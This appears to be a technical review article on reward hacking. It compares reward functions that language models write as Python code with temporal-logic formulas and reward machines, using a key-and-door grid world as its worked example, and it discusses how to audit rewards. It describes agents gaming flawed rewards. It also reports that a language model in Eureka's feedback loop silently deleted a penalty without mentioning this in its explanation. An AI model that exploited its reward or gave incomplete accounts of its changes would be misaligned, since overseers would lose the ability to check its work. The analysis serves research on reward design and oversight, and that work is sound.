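# Reward functions written by language models compared with formal specifications: auditing and reward hacking

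## Reward hacking and the claim that formal specifications prevent it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. A designer supplies a reward function, which gives the agent a numerical score at each step, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total score. Researchers have used the method to train game-playing programs, robot arms and, more recently, language models. The result depends heavily on how well the reward function matches what the designer wants, and the match is often poor.

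Language models can now write reward functions as program code, usually in Python ("reward code"). In an older approach, the designer states the task as a formal specification, in a language with exactly defined meaning, and a fixed procedure derives the reward from it. The specification may be a formula in temporal logic, which describes the order and timing of events, or a reward machine, a finite-state machine that gives reward as the task moves from stage to stage. Some proponents of formal specifications have offered them as a remedy for agents that exploit their rewards.

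### How an agent learns from reward

A grid world is a board of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. In this example, one square holds a key, the goal is behind a locked door, and some squares are lava. The agent must pick up the key, open the door and reach the goal, and it must never step on lava.

The state is everything that matters about the board at a given moment: where the agent stands, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. The actions are to move, pick up, drop and open. An episode is one attempt, from the starting square until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. A trajectory is the record of the states and actions in an episode. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and training means adjusting that network.

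The sum of rewards over an episode is the return, and Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the aim of training as the policy with the highest expected return. Most algorithms discount later rewards. They multiply a reward that lies *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number a little below one, so that the return becomes

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

As a rule of thumb, the agent then looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 100 steps when γ is 0.99. At that setting, ten points 100 steps away are worth about 3.7 points now.

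The simplest reward for the grid world is one point at the goal and nothing anywhere else. Such a sparse reward makes learning slow, because an agent that starts out moving at random may never reach the key, door and goal in order. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, describe the same problem in robotics, where a signal at the end of the task doesn't show whether the robot's last action helped, did nothing or undid earlier progress. Designers therefore add reward for partial progress, which is called reward shaping. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the classical arrangement, in which the agent trains to maximise the task reward plus the shaping term, while the researcher grades it on the task reward alone. Roy observes that a reward function has to make learning efficient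 and lead to the behaviour its designer intended, and that these aims often conflict.

### Specification gaming

Suppose the designer of the grid world gives the agent one point whenever it picks up the key and ten points for reaching the goal. The agent learns to pick up the key, drop it and pick it up again until time runs out.

If the key lies ten steps from the start, the goal forty steps beyond it, and the episode lasts at most 200 steps, this loop earns 95 points and the intended route earns 11. A learning algorithm that settles on the loop has therefore made no mistake. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the phenomenon in its title as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It is also called reward hacking. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues,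 2021) uses the two names interchangeably, but argues that both unfairly imply the agent is at fault when it has correctly optimised a flawed function.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified when it ranks outcomes differently from the designer's true preferences. They say hacking occurs when optimisation shifts behaviour towards outcomes that score well on the reward but badly on those preferences. They treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

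Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the reward function that a poorer algorithm would never have found. Sensible behaviour from a weak learner therefore does not show that a reward function is sound.

### The case for logic and the reply from code

In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) proposed temporal logic as a way to avoid reward hacking, which they named as one of the problems with hand-written rewards. Their example, taken from an earlier paper on AI safety, is an office-cleaning robot that earns reward each time it clears up a mess and so may learn to make messes it can then clean up. Under their proposal, the designer writes the task as a formula, and a fixed procedure computes the reward from it. This reward is the formula's robustness, a score that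 is positive when a trajectory satisfies the formula, negative when it violates it, and larger in magnitude the wider the margin.

There are good reasons to think that formal specifications prevent reward hacking. Many hand-written rewards are weighted sums that, for example, add reward for being near the goal and subtract it for being near an obstacle. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, call such sums "semantically ambiguous", since what they reward depends on the weights. A formula has one meaning. "Pick up the key, then open the door, then reach the goal, and never step on lava" is either true or false of an episode, and picking up the key repeatedly doesn't make it any truer. In a weighted sum, a high score on one term can also offset a failure on another. This can't happen when requirements are joined by "and",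 because their combined robustness is that of the worst-satisfied one, so a quick run to the goal can't make up for a step on lava.

The 2016 paper also reported an experiment on a real robot, which had to place a slice of bread in a toaster. The policy that Li and colleagues trained on the formula succeeded in all ten test trials. A policy trained on a comparison reward with three hand-tuned coefficients failed to learn when to open the gripper. The experiment covered only one task, and the comparison reward might have worked with better coefficients. But, as the researchers argued, an exhaustive search for them on a physical robot was infeasible.

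Their guarantee covers less than it seems to. Li and colleagues describe reward hacking as the problem of getting a complex specification accurately into a reward function, which assumes that the specification itself is correct. Krakovna and colleagues locate the gap between the written specification and the intended outcome. Robustness above zero guarantees that the formula holds, but not that it was the right formula. For example, the office robot could satisfy "eventually pick up some trash" by as wide a margin as one likes by tipping over the bin and picking up what spills. Wang and colleagues find a similar overconfidence in the training of language models, where people often assume that programmatic checkers such as unit tests are robust against hacking because they are objective, even though what they check is narrow.

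Defenders of reward code reply that code is readable too. *Eureka* (2023) describes a system in which a language model writes and revises reward functions. For a block-pushing task, the paper prints a human-written reward full of commented-out fragments of earlier attempts next to a generated reward, which it describes as "clean and interpretable" and open to human inspection and editing. *Text2Reward* (2023) also lets people correct mistakes. They watch the trained policy and describe in words what went wrong, and the language model revises the code. *GRACE* (2025) makes the stronger claim that rewards in Python are "inherently interpretable and verifiable".

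Code also has the advantage that anyone can run it. A designer can test a reward function on a made-up trajectory and see how much each component adds to the reward. Sample Eureka programs in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) return each component separately, with a comment explaining that this is for debugging. The system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) runs unit tests on every generated function and returns the failures to the language model for repair. Code can also easily express matters of degree. *Do It for HER* (2026) favours logic because it is close to human language, but acknowledges that the version used in most work is limited to yes-or-no statements.

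It is unclear how much of this is an advantage over logic. *Eureka* compares generated code with untidy human code, and *GRACE* compares code with unreadable neural networks, but neither compares code with formulas. Readability is also disputed: *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) faults Eureka's method for lacking interpretability and compositional structure. The unit tests establish that a function runs and returns output of the right shape and type, so the function that rewards every pick-up of the key would pass them. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires reward code to be faithful to the original intent as well as to compile and run. Zhang and colleagues consider reward programs relatively interpretable and easy to modify, but warn that a program can be precise as an implementation and still misaligned with the intended behaviour. The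 guarantee for formulas has the same limitation.

### What an audit has to establish

Both sides make claims about auditing, which means checking a written objective, ideally before an agent spends days maximising it. An auditor has to answer three questions, and an objective can do well on one and badly on another.

A reader must understand the language and know the task to judge whether the text correctly states what the designer meant. Most of the argument about interpretability concerns only this question.

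Reading a reward function may not be enough to tell whether a policy that maximises it would do what the designer meant. Every line of the key-and-goal reward looks reasonable, and the fault appears only when somebody adds up the reward for a whole episode. According to Roy, the effect of changing a reward function is hard to foresee because rewards accumulate over time, they are discounted, and the components compete with each other.

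Knox and colleagues showed that it is sometimes quite easy to find faults in a reward function before training. They devised eight sanity checks that do not depend on the learning algorithm and applied them to published reward functions for self-driving cars. One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. A sensible person would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions for which the researchers could calculate the returns gave the crash a higher return. Another check found the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have equal returns under each function. For all nine, that rate was at least as high as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver, though one function came from a racing game, to which that standard hardly applies.

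These faults could be found with arithmetic alone, without a training run, yet they were published. People wrote those reward functions, so the result doesn't measure how well language models write them, but it does suggest that a fault that can be found may still be missed. The study also shows that an auditor needs more than the text of the reward function. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode; for the rest, they had to write to the authors. Such details can change the outcome even when the reward function stays the same. If the grid world ended the episode whenever the agent dropped the key, the loop would earn one point instead of 95.

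The usual alternative to an audit is to train an agent, watch it, adjust the reward and try again. All eight driving papers whose authors described their design process to Knox and colleagues used some version of this method. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train for longer once they have settled on a final reward. If so, the trial runs may have ended before the agent would have found a loophole.

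### Errors of content, conversion and measurement

Gaming can enter at three places between the designer's wish and the number that reaches the agent.

An **error of content** occurs when a text states the wrong task. For example, a designer might specify the key, the door and the goal but forget the lava. The error is the same whether the text is in Python or in logic. Krakovna and colleagues describe this as a common failure, since the intended outcome consists of several conditions and it is easy to miss one. An omission might be easier to notice in a short list of explicit requirements than in a page of arithmetic, but that depends on how people read them, which exact semantics cannot settle.

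An **error of conversion** occurs when the specification is right but the numerical rewards derived from it reward something else. Suppose a designer wants to forbid lava and sets a penalty of one point for entering it, against ten points for reaching the goal. With γ at 0.99, a shortcut across one lava square that cuts the route from fifty steps to thirty raises the discounted value of the goal by about 1.35 points, while the discounted penalty is less than one point, so the agent takes the shortcut. Badly designed shaping rewards are also errors of conversion.

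Deriving the reward from a formula should help most with errors of this kind, because researchers can study the conversion rule once and reuse it for every task. Such errors can still occur, however. Li and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that an agent may focus entirely on one requirement if that requirement's score varies on a larger scale than the others, and they adjusted the scales by hand. Averaging robustness across episodes can also favor a less reliable policy. A policy that satisfies a formula by a margin of five in 80% of episodes and violates it by one in the rest has an average robustness of 3.8, so it beats a policy that always satisfies the formula by a margin of one. Rewarding the agent for the number of times it has satisfied the specification can bring back the incentive to go round in circles. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification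 Objectives* (2026) gives this count as a possible reward, along with a yes-or-no verdict on the whole trajectory.

An **error of measurement** occurs when the measured values don't match the actual state of the world. A formula about the key is built from propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the agent holds the key". A program or sensor model, called the labelling function, decides whether each proposition is true. If it labels "the agent holds the key" as true whenever the agent stands next to the key, the agent can satisfy that part of the formula without picking the key up. Reward code that reads the same faulty signal fails in the same way. In a simulator, the program can often read the true state directly, but Zhang and colleagues note that in real settings the relevant variables are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable. A reward that was sound in simulation can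 therefore acquire this error when the robot operates in the real world.

Simulator bugs are harder to classify under this scheme. When a simulated robot exploits faulty physics to slide along the ground instead of walking, the measurements are accurate, since the robot does move forward inside the simulation. The fault is probably one of content, because the text did not require walking. But Krakovna and colleagues trace such cases to assumptions about the physics that may never have occurred to the designer, and a designer is unlikely to write down such a condition in any language.

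## How language models write reward functions as code

A language model usually writes several candidate reward programs, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and the model uses the results to write new ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which introduces the BIRD benchmark, calls this process iterative reward design. People worked in a similar way before language models did. In a survey cited in *Eureka*, 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said that the results were suboptimal.

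### The loop and the problem it tries to solve

A round begins when the model receives a plain-language task description and information about the environment, often the simulator's source code. The model then writes candidate reward functions in Python. If the simulator comes with a hand-written reward, the researchers withhold it. Because training takes a lot of computation, many systems screen the candidates first. In BIRD's own runs, a candidate passes if it parses, has the expected inputs, uses no forbidden symbols, runs for one simulation step within 60 seconds, and returns finite numbers of the right shape. The system then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy on each remaining candidate. It grades the policies, keeps the best candidate or a few good ones, and gives them back to the model for revision.

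In one round recorded in the BIRD paper, the model wrote eight reward functions for pressing a button with a simulated robot arm, and all eight passed the screening. After a million training steps on each, the best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.

The formal statement of the task, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* credits to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), is known as the reward design problem:

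R* ∈ arg max E[F(A_M(R))], over all R in 𝓡

𝓡 is the set of candidate reward functions, and M is the environment. A_M(R) is the policy that the learning procedure A produces when it trains in M on the reward R. F is the benchmark score researchers use to grade the trained policy, such as its success rate. E is the average over the randomness of training. The best reward is the one whose trained policy scores highest on F on average.

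R and F can look quite different, and the designer's intention enters the equation only through F. In the grid world, F might be the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal without touching lava, while R gives reward for the key, the door and much else. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested searches, an outer one that uses the task score to choose a reward function and an inner one that looks for a policy without using that score.

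### The key-and-door task as code

The function below is an invented example in the format that Eureka's prompt requires, with a total reward and a dictionary of its components. `prev` and `now` are the states before and after the agent's latest action.

```python
def compute_reward(prev, now):
    pickup = 1.0 * (now.has_key and not prev.has_key)
    unlock = 2.0 * (now.door_open and not prev.door_open)
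    if not now.has_key:
        target = now.key_pos
    elif not now.door_open:
        target = now.door_pos
    else:
        target = now.goal_pos
    near = 0.1 * math.exp(-distance(now.agent_pos, target) / 5.0)
    lava = -1.0 * now.on_lava
    goal = 10.0 * (now.agent_pos == now.goal_pos)
    parts = {"pickup": pickup, "unlock": unlock, "near": near, "lava": lava, "goal": goal}
    return sum(parts.values()), parts
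```

Most of what a reader needs in order to check it is not in the code:

| Lines | What they do | What a reader must know |
|---|---|---|
| `pickup` | Pay 1 point when the agent takes the key | Whether the agent can drop the key and take it again |
| `unlock` | Pay 2 points when the door opens | Whether anything can close the door again |
| `if` to `target` | Choose what the agent should approach | Whether the agent keeps the key after unlocking. If the simulator removes it, these lines send the agent back to the key's square |
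| `near` | Pay up to 0.1 points a step for being close to the target | Whether `distance` goes around walls or through them, how long an episode lasts, and the discount factor |
| `lava` | Subtract 1 point for each step on lava | Whether lava ends the episode, and how many steps a shortcut would save |
| `goal` | Pay 10 points on the goal square | Whether reaching the goal ends the episode. If it doesn't, the agent collects 10 points for every step it stays there |
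| `parts`, `return` | Add everything up | How large each component becomes over a whole episode |

The `pickup` line has the familiar fault of rewarding the agent again each time it drops and retakes the key. The designer can't simply restrict the reward to the first pick-up, because the function receives only two consecutive states, and neither records whether the agent has held the key before.

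The fault in `near` is harder to spot because its effect depends on the discount factor γ, which does not appear in the code. Suppose the agent stands beside the goal with 150 steps left. Stepping onto the goal earns 10.1 points and ends the episode. Without discounting, waiting until the last step and then moving earns about 22 points, so the agent should wait. With γ at 0.99, waiting is worth only about 8.6 points, so the agent steps onto the goal immediately.

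### Eureka

*Eureka* made the loop widely known in 2023. It used GPT-4 without example rewards or templates. A script extracted the part of the simulator's source code that computes the agent's observations, so the prompt included the names of the available variables. Leaving out the rest of the code kept the prompt short and hid the simulator's internals.

The search resembles evolution. In each round, the model wrote 16 reward functions, and the system trained a policy on each and kept the function whose policy had the highest F. The model then wrote 16 new versions of that function for the next round. Each run lasted five rounds, and the researchers did five runs per task, for a total of 400 reward functions.

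An F score alone does not show why a reward worked or failed, so Eureka also recorded the value of every reward component at intervals during training and gave these figures to the model as text, with some advice. For example, if a component's value hardly changes, the learning algorithm probably can't optimise it as written, and the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. In one run with a humanoid robot, the reward for speed rose from about 1 to 204 during training while the reward for posture stayed near 3.3. The model had written both as exponentials with the same scale, so they looked balanced in the code, and only the training figures showed that speed would far outweigh posture. In the next round the model changed both scales and added a penalty for energy use.

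The researchers tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks involving ten kinds of robot. Each task also had a reward function written by experts. Eureka's rewards did as well or better on all nine tasks in one suite and on 15 of 20 two-handed manipulation tasks in the other. These 24 tasks are the 83% on which the abstract says Eureka outperforms human experts. The average normalised improvement was 52%, after the researchers capped some very large gains. When Eureka ran without the component figures, its average score on the nine tasks fell by 28.6%. All these comparisons use F, the same score that guided the search, so they show Eureka was good at raising F.

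The generated rewards often correlated only weakly with the human ones. On a cabinet-opening task, one of the best generated rewards had a correlation of −0.30 with the expert's reward and scored nearly twelve times as well. An auditor therefore can't judge a reward's quality by how closely it resembles a familiar one.

The paper also includes enough code to test its claim that the rewards are easy to inspect. For a task in which a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation, the model added an "angular velocity penalty", described in its output as a way to discourage fast spinning. When the speed exceeds 5, the code subtracts exp(−10 × (speed − 5)). This is close to 1 just above the threshold but only 0.007 at a speed of 5.5, so the penalty almost disappears as the object spins faster. A comment in the function also labels one variable as the scaling factor for the rotation reward,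 but the formula uses a hard-coded 20 instead, so editing the variable would change nothing. F still rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after this revision. The increase may be chance, since Eureka trained only one policy on each intermediate candidate, but the search compared candidates only by score.

In a variant of the method, a person's comments replaced the automatic feedback. The task was to make the humanoid run, for which the usual F measures only forward progress. The person complained first of squat jumps, then of a "duck walk", then of hopping on one foot. When the model revised the reward function to stop the hopping, it deleted the penalty for a low torso that it had added one round earlier. The model did not mention the deletion in its explanation, and the person had to ask it to restore the penalty. Anyone auditing such a process therefore has to compare each version of the reward function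 with the previous one.

The final version still contained a faulty line. Its comment describes a penalty for having both feet off the ground, but the code reads positions 54 and 55 of the observation vector. In the observation code that the paper prints, those positions hold forces at two joints, and the force sensors begin at position 75. Finding this error requires counting through a vector of 108 numbers. Most of the 20 people who watched videos of the trained policy still preferred it to the policy from the best automatically selected reward, although it ran a little slower.

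### People in the loop and real robots

*Text2Reward*, also from 2023, gives the model a compact description of the environment instead of the environment's source code. Experts write the description as commented Python classes and add a list of useful functions. The system can also retrieve a verified reward function for a similar task as an example. It runs the generated code and returns any errors to the model, which reduced the error rate from 10% to near zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards trained policies about as well as expert-written ones, or better.

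Text2Reward relies on comments from people, rather than a benchmark score, to choose between candidates. These people see a video of the trained policy and its learning curve, but not the code. In one case, the instruction to make a four-legged robot lie down did not specify which side should face up, and a user's comment settled it. Such comments can reveal that an instruction is incomplete, which comparing the code with the instruction would not do. But people can comment only after training, and they can find only faults that are visible on video.

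The paper also describes a generated reward that did better than the expert's on a door-opening task because it left out the final stage, in which the robot steadies the door. This made the task easier to learn, and the robot finished it "in a slightly different manner". Whether that was an improvement depends on whether the designer wanted the door steadied.

Reward functions for real robots must also encourage safe behaviour. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DrEureka* that a policy can often raise its simulated score by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally, so a search that ranks reward functions by that score tends to favour those without safety terms. Their system extends Eureka by adding a request for stable, smooth and safe behaviour to the prompt. The researchers preferred this to adding penalties afterwards, because too large a penalty can make the robot so cautious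 that it barely moves.

DrEureka also prepares the policy for physical conditions that the simulator gets wrong. It varies one parameter at a time, such as friction, and finds the range in which the first policy still works. The language model then chooses which parameters to vary during training and how widely, a technique called domain randomisation. On a real four-legged robot with a target speed of 2 metres per second, the resulting policies averaged 1.66 metres per second, against 1.32 for a human-designed set-up. A policy from plain Eureka did not walk at all, though it lacked both the randomisation and the safety instruction. In another test, a robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube. The policies turned it by 4.7 radians on average and 9.4 at best, against 3.2 for the human design.

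The safety instruction changes the reward code the model writes, but Ma and colleagues still select the reward with the highest task score in simulation. That score does not favour a candidate with an effective penalty on motor force over one whose penalty is too small to matter.

### What the benchmark score passes on

Since the search keeps the reward with the highest F, a fault in F can affect the chosen reward even if it isn't visible in any line of the code. Suppose F in the grid world counts only how often the agent reaches the goal in time, because the researchers forgot about lava. Some candidates will penalise lava heavily and others lightly. A light penalty lets the agent take shortcuts and reach the goal in time more often, so the search picks a candidate with a light penalty. An auditor who reads the chosen reward will find a lava penalty and may well be satisfied.

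Real benchmark scores have gaps of this kind. In Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks on which BIRD tests its methods, an episode counts as successful if the success flag is set on at least one step, so a robot can put an object in place, knock it away, and still succeed. *Eureka* lists two tasks that are both described as closing an open door, but the printed F requires a distance above 0.5 for one and the same distance below 0.5 for the other. This may be a misprint, but if the description and F do disagree, the model writes rewards to fit the description while the search keeps those that lead to the highest F. An auditor therefore needs to see F and the task description as well as the reward code.

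Some newer methods never use the benchmark score during the search. The BIRD paper calls these methods unsupervised and those that do use the score supervised. In RDA, an unsupervised method, a vision-language model (which takes both images and text) divides the instruction into subtasks and rates video frames of each trained policy against them. Because the ratings are based on the instruction, the model can give a low rating to behaviour that a coarse success rate would accept.

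But in BIRD's tests, the judge saw only 20 evenly spaced frames from each rollout, or one frame for every 50 steps in a 1,000-step episode. In a 200-step episode of the grid world, a single step on lava would probably fall between frames. Frames also don't show forces, and speeds are hard to judge from a few of them. The judge was least accurate on policies with high benchmark scores, where its ratings differed from the score by about 0.42 on average on a scale from zero to one, almost twice as much as for weaker policies. Some of that gap may come from faults in the score, since human raters also found high-scoring policies that moved unnaturally. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards and also judged the results, so a misunderstanding of the task could affect both.

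### Fourteen methods and what later rounds change

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* expresses 14 published methods as configurations of the same loop. The methods differ mainly in what ranks the candidates and in how the search uses earlier results.

| Method | What ranks the candidates in BIRD | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Reward Search | Benchmark score | Tries every reward in a small set, with no language model |
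| Language to Rewards | Nothing | The model sets the weights of ready-made reward terms, and a planner acts on them without training a policy |
| Eureka | Benchmark score | Revises the best candidate using component figures |
| Text2Reward | Nothing | A person comments on videos |
| DrEureka | Benchmark score | Adds a safety instruction and domain randomisation |
| REvolve | Benchmark score (human preferences in the original) | Keeps several separate populations of rewards |
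| CARD | Nothing, though the model sees the score | Before training, checks that a reward ranks stored successes above failures |
| RF-Agent | Benchmark score | Searches a tree of earlier rewards |
| R* | Benchmark score | Swaps components between rewards and refits their numbers |
| ROSKA | Benchmark score | Starts each policy partly from the previous best one |
| LaRes | Benchmark score | Trains several agents that share their experience |
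| LIMEN | Benchmark score | Also searches over what the agent observes |
| Gran Turismo | A language model's preferences between described clips | Designs rewards for a racing game without a score |
| RDA | A vision-language model's rating | Judges each subtask separately |

The researchers compared six of these methods on up to 21 tasks. Each method trained 40 policies per search, except CARD, which trained far fewer. REvolve did best overall, and the others were hard to tell apart. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped. Two of these were summarising the feedback to the model and keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward function. The researchers then combined a few simple choices into a new method based on RDA. It has no access to the benchmark score, but it ranked above every published method that does,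 except REvolve.

More elaborate searches continue to appear. Chang and colleagues criticise Eureka for building each round only on the previous one, so a bad round can displace a better reward from an earlier one. Their system keeps the five best rewards and gives the model three roles: proposing unusual rewards, making cautious refinements, and combining good rewards. On a scale where human-written rewards score 1, it averaged 2.49 across six tasks, against 1.46 for Eureka. BIRD did not test this system, and many of the additions it did test brought no consistent gain on new tasks.

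The BIRD paper also found that extra rounds bring diminishing returns. It suggests that this is because most generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tune the weights without changing the structure. As further evidence, it measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's hand-written one, on a scale where zero means that both have the same optimal policies. Across four methods and ten Meta-World tasks, the distance fell significantly in only one of the 40 combinations and rose in ten. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because a reward can change a great deal while staying equally far from the hand-written one. The comparison also used only situations that a competent policy encounters, so it would miss a loophole in other situations.

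If the structure settles early, an auditor may not have to reread the whole function after every round. But reading helps least with the weights. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (Zeng, Mu and Shao, 2024) reports that a model chose a target height of 0.3 metres for a robot's torso and, when asked why, called the value "arbitrary". In the paper's own method, the model proposes the structure, and a statistical procedure adjusts the numbers until the reward ranks the robot's attempts as the model does. The resulting weights fit the rankings, but they come with no stated reasons that a reader could check.

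A small change in a weight can also reverse the agent's behaviour. In the earlier example of the shortcut across lava, raising the penalty from one point to two would make the agent go around.

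## How temporal logic formulas and reward machines produce rewards

The Python function for the key-and-door task can't detect whether the agent has held the key before. Temporal logic describes whole histories, so a designer can write "the agent has held the key at some point" directly. A fixed procedure then converts that statement into a reward at every step, and its details affect what the agent learns.

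### The key-and-door task as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and adds operators for time:

| Formula | Reading | When it is true |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p is true at the next step |
| F p | eventually p | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p | always p | p is true now and at every later step |
| p U q | p until q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |

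The original logic describes runs that never end. Episodes do end, so most work on rewards uses a version for finite sequences, LTLf, in which "always" means "at every step until the episode ends". In this version, the running example is

F(key ∧ F(door ∧ F goal)) ∧ G ¬lava

Here "key" means the agent holds the key, "door" means the door is open, "goal" means the agent is on the goal square, and "lava" means the agent is on lava. The formula is true of an episode if the agent is never on lava and there is a step when it holds the key, a step no earlier than that when the door is open, and a step no earlier than the second when the agent is on the goal square.

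The brackets enforce the order of events. Without them, F key ∧ F door ∧ F goal accepts the three events in any order. Even with the brackets, the formula allows the agent to open the door before it has the key, provided that the door is open at some point afterwards. This is harmless as long as the simulator's lock works. A designer who doesn't want to rely on the lock can add ¬door U key, which requires the door to stay shut until the agent holds the key.

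### From the formula to an automaton

To reward the agent during an episode, a program has to know which part of the formula is still unfulfilled. It can find out by rewriting the formula after each step. "Eventually p" is true now if p is true now, or if "eventually p" is true at the next step, so the program deletes the parts that have come true and carries the rest forward. The running example has only five possible remainders:

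| What has happened | What remains |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | F(key ∧ F(door ∧ F goal)) ∧ G ¬lava |
| The agent has held the key | F(door ∧ F goal) ∧ G ¬lava |
| Then the door was open | F goal ∧ G ¬lava |
| Then the agent was on the goal | G ¬lava |
| The agent has touched lava | The formula is false, whatever happens next |

Each remainder becomes a state of a finite automaton, which changes state according to which propositions are true at each step. Software can do the whole conversion; *Do It for HER* uses the LTLf2DFA library. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, however, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) object that the translation typically produces large automata, which can obscure the original task.

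The automaton still needs a rule for assigning rewards. In the simplest scheme, which Adalat and Belardinelli (2026) describe in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, it outputs 1 in accepting states, where the history so far satisfies the formula, and 0 in all others. If the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal, the agent therefore receives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, as with the `goal` line in the Python function.

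The agent has to see the automaton's state as well as the environment's. In an example from *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025), a robot must reach region A and then region B. Between the two regions, it should head for A if it hasn't been there yet and for B if it has, so its position alone doesn't determine which way to go. Standard learning algorithms assume that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action (the Markov property), and a reward that depends on history breaks this assumption. The usual remedy is to train the policy on pairs (s, u), where s is the environment's state and u is the automaton's. The reward then depends only on the current pair and the action, so any standard algorithm can be used.

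Meng and colleagues tested a simple simulated point robot on ten tasks, keeping the reward the same and varying what the policy could observe. The robot completed the tasks in 85% of attempts when the policy could observe a clock and flags that recorded the robot's progress, 48% with only the clock, and 11% with neither.

### Reward machines

A designer can also write the automaton directly and attach rewards to it. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. A later paper from the same group, *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), defines a simple reward machine over a set of propositions P as a tuple (U, u₀, T, δᵤ, δᵣ):

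- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the initial one.
- T is a set of terminal states, which end the task.
- δᵤ : U × 2^P → U ∪ T is the transition function. It takes the current machine state and the set of propositions that are true at this step, and returns the next machine state.
- δᵣ : U × 2^P → ℝ is the reward function. It takes the same inputs and returns a number.

With the rewards from the Python function, the key-and-door task becomes this machine:

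| Machine state | True at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no key so far) | lava | failed | 0 |
| u₀ | key, not lava | u₁ | 1 |
| u₀ | neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (has held the key) | lava | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | door, not lava | u₂ | 2 |
| u₁ | neither | u₁ | 0 |
| u₂ (door has been open) | lava | failed | 0 |
| u₂ | goal, not lava | finished | 10 |
| u₂ | neither | u₂ | 0 |

If the agent drops the key and picks it up again, it earns no further reward, because the machine is already in u₁ and no transition from u₁ rewards picking up the key. The loop that earned 95 points under the first reward now earns one point. A shortcut across lava also earns nothing, since lava ends the episode before the agent reaches the goal.

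These protections depend on this particular table. A designer might reasonably add a transition from u₁ back to u₀ for when the agent drops the key, since it then needs the key again. The agent could then once more earn a point for every pick-up. In the general definition, each machine state outputs a reward function instead of a number. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a machine with a single state can then express any reward that depends only on the latest step. The Python function is therefore already a reward machine, and it still has the same faults. Reward code could also keep the same record as u₁ in a variable that persists between steps, but its author would have to remember to include that variable in the policy's input.

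A reward machine can express sequences, loops, choices and prohibitions. It has finitely many states, so it can't keep an unlimited count, such as the number of times the agent has visited a square.

### How learning uses the machine

A learning algorithm can usually only query the reward function and observe the result. A reward machine also shows the algorithm the stages of the task, and Toro Icarte and colleagues describe several ways to use this information. In their example task, a robot on a grid has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations.

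Suppose the robot enters the office before it has coffee. It earns nothing, and an ordinary algorithm learns only that going to the office doesn't help it get coffee. An algorithm with access to the transition table can also work out what the same move would have earned if the robot had been carrying coffee. After each real step, it can add one training example for every machine state. These examples are accurate because the machine's state doesn't affect how the robot moves. The researchers call them counterfactual experiences and prove that simple table-based Q-learning, a standard algorithm, still converges to an optimal policy when it uses them.

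Another method trains a separate sub-policy for each transition of the reward machine and a higher-level policy that chooses between them. This can be fast but may produce a worse solution. Each sub-policy is trained to complete its own transition as quickly as possible, so the robot goes to the nearest coffee machine even when a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter. An audit of the reward machine would not find this problem, because the reward machine is correct.

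The algorithm can also compute a shaping reward from the reward machine itself. It treats the machine as a small decision problem, calculates the value of each machine state, and adds a reward based on the differences between those values. This added reward doesn't change which policies are best. Adalat and Belardinelli note that the calculation ignores the environment, so it doesn't help the agent find its way to the key.

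Gómez Ruiz and colleagues tested a machine much like the running example, in which agents had to pick up a key and open a door on grids of increasing size. Some agents saw the machine's state and earned rewards on its transitions. The others received only the environment's own reward, which is close to 1 for a quick success and 0 for a failure. Both groups did equally well on the 7 × 7 grid. On the largest grid, 12 × 12, the agents with the machine averaged 0.98 on the environment's reward, while the others averaged 0.20, which corresponds to one success in five training runs. The comparison doesn't show whether the extra reward or the extra information made the difference.

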